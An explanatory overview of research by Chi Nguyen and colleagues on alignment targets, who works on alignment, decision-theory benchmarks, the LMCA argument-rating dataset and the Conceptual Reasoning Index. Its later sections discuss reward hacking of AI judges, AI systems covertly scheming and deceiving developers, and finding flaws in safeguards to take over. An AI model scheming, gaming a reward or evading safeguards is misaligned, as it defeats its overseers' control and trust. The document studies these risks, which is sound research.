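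Their main example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. In this version, delegates representing everyone's improved views negotiate in a parliament. The negotiating rules give extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and the most influence to any group that wants to hurt everyone else as much as possible. Cederborg writes in *A short summary of what I have been posting about* that this flaw went unnoticed for more than a decade.

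The rules came from a method the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for a person unsure which ethical theory is right. The flaw mattered little for that use because ethical theories rarely require that their rivals suffer. It matters more among billions of people, because some of them want others to suffer.

Majority rule has a different weakness, which is that it ignores how strongly people care. If 51% of people slightly preferred that the other 49% suffer as much as possible, an AI system that always chose the option able to beat every other in a head-to-head vote would carry out that wish. A government that tried this would face difficulties and resistance, but a sufficiently powerful AI system might not.

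Many researchers would leave such questions until controllable AI can stop rival projects and give humanity time to think. Cederborg and Nguyen reply that the people in charge might still hurry. A coalition of governments could launch an independent system before an election or before the coalition collapses, using whatever target looked best at the time.

They also don't expect AI assistants to make present work unnecessary. An assistant that helps "us" get what "we" want needs some rule for settling disagreements among us, and choosing that rule already decides part of the target. A weaker assistant might avoid this problem but offer less help. Artificially enhanced humans might be useful, but they could be much better at building a system to a given target than at noticing what is wrong with the target.

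LessWrong readers raised several doubts. One expected targets to evolve from documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Another agreed that current proposals looked disastrous but doubted that governments or armed forces would ever surrender power to an independent system. This reader thought the next two or three years were better spent slowing AI progress. A third believed that nobody should ever build such a system. Cederborg replied that finding a flaw in a target could help persuade a project to stop, even if nobody ever finds a good one.

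That is a good answer to the charge that the work is useless, but it doesn't show that the work should take priority. Cederborg conceded to the second critic that another project might well be a better use of the critic's time. Interest has not obviously grown since. In a comment on *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025), Seth Herd wrote that the subject had fallen out of favour as people concentrated on understanding and directing current AI.

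### How many people work directly on alignment?

In June 2026, Nguyen and Peter Barnett published a short notice titled *PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment*. They wrote it after talking to someone who assumed that much of the AI safety community was trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans). They later added "directly" and "superintelligent" to the title and called the original unnecessarily provocative.

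As evidence, they list in *PSA* the groups and people they know of: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues an approach of Christiano's; probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and scattered academic and independent researchers. They count most other safety work as indirect, including tests of dangerous capabilities, policy, and methods for controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. They are less sure how to classify research on why systems become misaligned, or work on current models that might help with later ones. They do not call this division of labour a mistake, and say neither of them works on alignment.

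The commenter who wrote the longest objection to *PSA* considers ARC's work among the most promising. They estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who study how to supervise current models, understand how they work internally and make them honest, because this research is likely to remain useful as models improve. Another commenter asked why ARC's speculative work on understanding models should count when similar work on today's systems does not. Readers also named groups missing from the list.

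Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from current models will apply to superintelligent ones. One commenter suggested that the post may reflect doubt about this, because the easiest methods to develop now may depend on the models being weak. Others pointed out that engineers built steam engines about a century before anyone understood thermodynamics. The reply was that early engineers could survive their mistakes, whereas a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone. A list of organisations can't settle this, and the estimate of a few hundred is one person's judgement. The notice does support the narrower claim that few people work mainly on methods meant to hold at any level of capability.

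It complicates the starting point of the 2024 priorities but doesn't revise them, because it doesn't rank or recommend any kinds of work. In 2024, Nguyen wrote that most AI safety effort went into making sure humans could control AI, which made the alternatives look neglected. If very few people are working directly on the hardest part of that problem, it may be neglected too. Nguyen has nevertheless kept working on one item from the 2024 list, making AI systems reason better about philosophical questions. According to the list, experiments on decision theory would first need a benchmark, and Nguyen later helped build one.

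## How do Nguyen and colleagues test AI reasoning that cannot be checked against an answer?

In late 2024, Oesterheld, Nguyen and colleagues published the decision-theory benchmark that Nguyen's list had called for, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some are capability questions, such as what CDT or EDT recommends in a given situation, and these have a correct answer. Others are attitude questions, which ask what the model itself would do, and philosophers disagree about many of the answers.

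*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between language models, gives examples of both attitude and capability questions. In one attitude question, exact copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which one chooses first but the other can't see the choice. One capability question is whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before she plays Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

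The mask matters if Alice follows EDT. If she can see what the boxes contain, taking both is no longer evidence that the million is missing, so she will take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million. If she wears the mask and the predictor knows it, taking one box is still evidence that the million is there, so she takes one and probably gets the million. If she followed CDT, she would take both boxes with or without the mask, so she would gain nothing by wearing it.

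The same paper also uses the questions to measure how similar two models are, by counting how often they choose the same answer. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time.

The early results are out of date. While working on the questions, the team saw Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 prefer an action because 0 is greater than 1. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. But a model can know exactly what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends and still be poor at judging whether CDT is a good theory, and there is no answer key for checking that judgment.

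### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

In *Chi Nguyen's Shortform*, Nguyen (2025) asked for volunteers to help with a different approach. Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper wanted language models to assist with their research on acausal interactions, and the first step was to train a model to judge critiques of arguments. Volunteers would study decision theory or a related subject from a reading list and write critiques as they went, with feedback from the three researchers. Nguyen could offer little or no pay. Occasional help was welcome because the project needed critiques of widely varying quality. Nguyen also asked for help with tedious jobs such as turning PDFs full of equations into usable text.

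The approach assumes that people who can't settle a philosophical question can often still agree on how good a particular argument is. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, including Nguyen, Kastner and Perez, 2026) illustrates this with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. One critic might object that the view conflicts with our intuitions about cases like the trolley problem, and another that it breaks down when the total welfare is infinite. Both objections are sensible if the utilitarian hasn't addressed them, but the second is nearly irrelevant if the utilitarian has limited the claim to finite cases.

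Each item in the dataset contains a position, a critique of it and expert ratings from 0 to 1. The raters judge how central the disputed point is to the position, how successfully the critique attacks that point, and how correct and clear the critique is. They also rate how much of the critique is irrelevant and whether it keeps to one issue, and give an overall score.

One position is meant to derive an "ought" from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But a report of what someone believes is a factual claim, even if the belief is a moral one. Oesterheld and Cooper gave this critique an overall score of 0, and Nguyen gave it 0.05.

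A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, because if all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same three raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reached the wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

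Human raters can also agree on a critique's overall score but differ on its centrality and strength. Cooper and another rater, Lukas Finnveden, both gave 0.35 overall to a critique of approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. Cooper rated its centrality 0.50 and its strength 0.67, while Finnveden chose 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying each rater's two numbers gives similar results, 0.335 for Cooper and 0.32 for Finnveden, so the team uses the product of centrality and strength when it scores models on the separate dimensions.

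The paper's other measure compares pairs of critiques of the same position. A model's loss is zero if it ranks the pair in the same order as the human rater. If it reverses them, its loss is the difference between the human ratings, so the loss is 0.8 for critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.1 for critiques rated 0.5 and 0.4. In the paper's 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

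Newer and larger models from the same company usually did better. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, slightly helping Claude Opus 4.1 and slightly hurting Claude Sonnet 4. The team's best guess was that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

In November 2025, Nguyen announced that researchers could request about 500 of the more than 1,000 critiques rated by then. Nguyen called the dataset half-baked but thought it was the best of its kind. Few of the items were about AI safety or decision theory, the subjects the team cared about most. The team planned to share the dataset mainly with people it knew or could easily vet.

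Outside researchers have since used it in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) to compare how well models rate the critiques before and after training. The team has not released the prompt it used for its published results, so the researchers wrote their own and warn that their absolute scores are not comparable with the team's.

### How much depends on one rater?

The dataset, now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), had grown by August 2026 to 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the arguments, and Oesterheld had rated the other 16. Given these totals, more than half of the arguments must have only one rating. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how closely it matches Cooper's judgement.

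In the 2025 version, Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, Oesterheld 211, Kastner 130 and Nguyen 103. Finnveden and Lukas Gloor contributed the rest. To check Cooper's ratings, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. The team reports that human raters agreed with one another much more than with the models. It keeps the original ratings whenever someone revises a score after discussion.

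This is decent evidence that Cooper's ratings are not just personal taste. It is weaker evidence that the ratings are correct, because most of the raters built the dataset together and may tend to miss the same things. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest AI judges. This can catch oversights, but it could also shift the human ratings towards the models' ratings.

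Another problem is that a model might do well by recognising who wrote a critique, because AI-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak and long ones by the team are almost always strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up project on LMCA, looked into this by training Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small Chinese model, to predict the expert ratings.

Before training, the model scored 29% of the worst AI-written critiques in one test set at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the worst human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high. Overall, training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't merely memorised the wording. It could still have relied on cues that survive rewording.

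The researchers hope to use judges like this to train models to produce better arguments. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, because a model could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), which the team launched in August 2026. Two smaller benchmarks make up the rest.

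| Benchmark | What it contains | Weight | Estimated ceiling | Points towards the CRI at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 1,461 arguments against 560 texts, with 2,140 expert ratings | 60% | 85 | 51 |
| ACCoRD | 567 human-checked consistency constraints | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| DTBench capabilities | 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Total | | 100% | | 91 |

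Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that is consistently harsher than the experts can still score well if its ratings rise and fall with theirs. Even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the human ratings are noisy.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) asks separate instances of a model for related probabilities or preferences and checks whether the answers are consistent, which requires no expert opinion about the right answer. For example, the probability of A can't be lower than the probability of A and B together. If one instance gives a 20% chance that governments will pause AI development, and another gives a 30% chance that they will pause it and that the pause will last ten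 years, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

AI models generated nearly 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types, and the team checked and approved the 567 that count towards the index. A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, so a high score does not prove good judgement. Cooper and colleagues rely more on the inference that inconsistent answers to a set of questions are a good reason not to trust the model's reasoning about them.

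DTBench capabilities includes only questions with correct answers. The 130 attitude questions don't count towards the index, which is meant to measure skill rather than agreement with the team's opinions.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6 (±2.1), about 17 points below the estimated ceiling. The best companies' scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. DTBench was already close to its limit, so most further gains would have to come from LMCA and ACCoRD. The team loosely expected LMCA to start reaching its limit in about a year.

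It is unclear how much the index measures something separate from general ability. In the 2025 results, models ranked on LMCA much as they did on other benchmarks. But Claude Fable 5 scored below Opus 5 on the CRI, although it beat Opus 5 on many outside tests. It scored lower even though the team used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused to answer.

### Do better reasoners reject causal decision theory?

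In August 2026, the team reported an unexpected result from the attitude questions. Among Anthropic's models, skill on DTBench and rejection of CDT's answers had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Among OpenAI's models, the correlation was 0.55. A straight line would account for about 94% of the variation in attitudes among Anthropic's models and about 30% among OpenAI's. The correlation for all developers together was 0.8, and leaving out Anthropic reduced it only to 0.78.

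Among Anthropic's flagship models, rejection of CDT correlated as closely with release date as with understanding of decision theory. Better understanding may lead models to reject CDT, as critics of CDT would expect, but the cause could also be anything else that Anthropic changed steadily from one model to the next.

Readers on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic may have trained its models on more text from the site, where many writers reject CDT, and that other companies' models may have picked up the same views by training on Claude's outputs. They also suggested that training models to interact with one another might favour cooperative answers. Nguyen raised the possibility that Claude predicts what Anthropic wants.

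One reader found that Fable takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default but takes only one if told to ignore what most philosophers think. This suggests that some of the answers reflect deference to perceived authority rather than a settled view.

The team tested a simpler explanation, that all models lean equally towards EDT but weaker ones make more mistakes in working out what it recommends. If so, a model's general skill should not help predict its choice in a scenario once we account for how well it understands that scenario. The team found that general skill still helped predict the choice, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

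A better test would compare the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, which keeps the training the same. The team tried this, but extra effort improved the models' skill too little for the comparison to be very informative.

A model can reject CDT without accepting EDT. The questions rarely distinguish EDT from functional decision theory, and when asked directly, models typically say they prefer functional decision theory, or a close relative of it, over EDT.

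### Should anyone try to improve conceptual reasoning first?

Nguyen and colleagues want to improve AI systems' conceptual reasoning as well as measure it. Cooper and colleagues argue that once AI systems can do expert-level work on reducing AI risk, they may produce far more of it than humans can unaided. It therefore matters a lot whether they become useful for this work before they become dangerous. Without a deliberate effort, conceptual reasoning is likely to lag behind because it is hard to check.

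In announcing the index on LessWrong, Cooper adds that much safety work is about systems more capable than any human, which have no obvious precedent, and that people may have to get some decisions right the first time. Joe Carlsmith similarly writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which humanity is fairly good at evaluating, but that the more conceptual parts may be harder to judge. He thinks people should try to automate those too.

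*A basic case for accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities*, a longer piece that Redwood Research later published on its blog, argues that alignment and other important work need especially strong reasoning of this kind.

A common objection is that better conceptual reasoning would speed up AI progress in general. AI researchers also make judgements that have no clear answer, and a method developed for philosophy might work elsewhere. One critic on LessWrong pointed to the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers but helped lead to today's reasoning models. Faster progress would leave less time for work that AI can't easily speed up, such as persuading legislators to support a pause. The critic also doubted that AI's lack of skill is the main obstacle to handing over safety research, because people would first have to trust the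 systems.

A researcher who worked on the decision-theory questions replied that AI companies already put enormous effort into general abilities, so a small team is unlikely to add much. The researcher compared the work to teaching models Ainu, a language with very few speakers, which could make them much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them better at debating ethics in general. The comparison fits datasets about particular philosophical topics better than it fits new training methods, which the researcher agreed probably do spread to other uses.

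The same researcher was more worried about abilities that would help an AI system take over but that companies aren't trying to develop, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around it. A small team working on those abilities could make things noticeably worse.

williawa (2026) challenged this point more directly in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*. williawa thinks current AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. For example, a system with slightly wrong goals might never work out that they give it a reason to deceive its developers.

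If so, fixing the weakness would produce coherent, misaligned agents sooner, while their other abilities were less advanced. People would then have less time to get useful safety work out of systems that are good at narrower tasks but don't yet scheme. The Redwood post had acknowledged this risk and called it much more important than the effect on the speed of AI progress. Its writers expected conceptual reasoning to help safety more than it helped scheming, while williawa expects it to help scheming more.

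Both sides agree that the skill has the two effects but disagree about which is larger. The benchmarks can't settle this because they measure how well a model judges an argument, not what it does with the conclusion. A more informative test would compare models of similar general ability but different CRI scores to see whether the better conceptual reasoners scheme more often.
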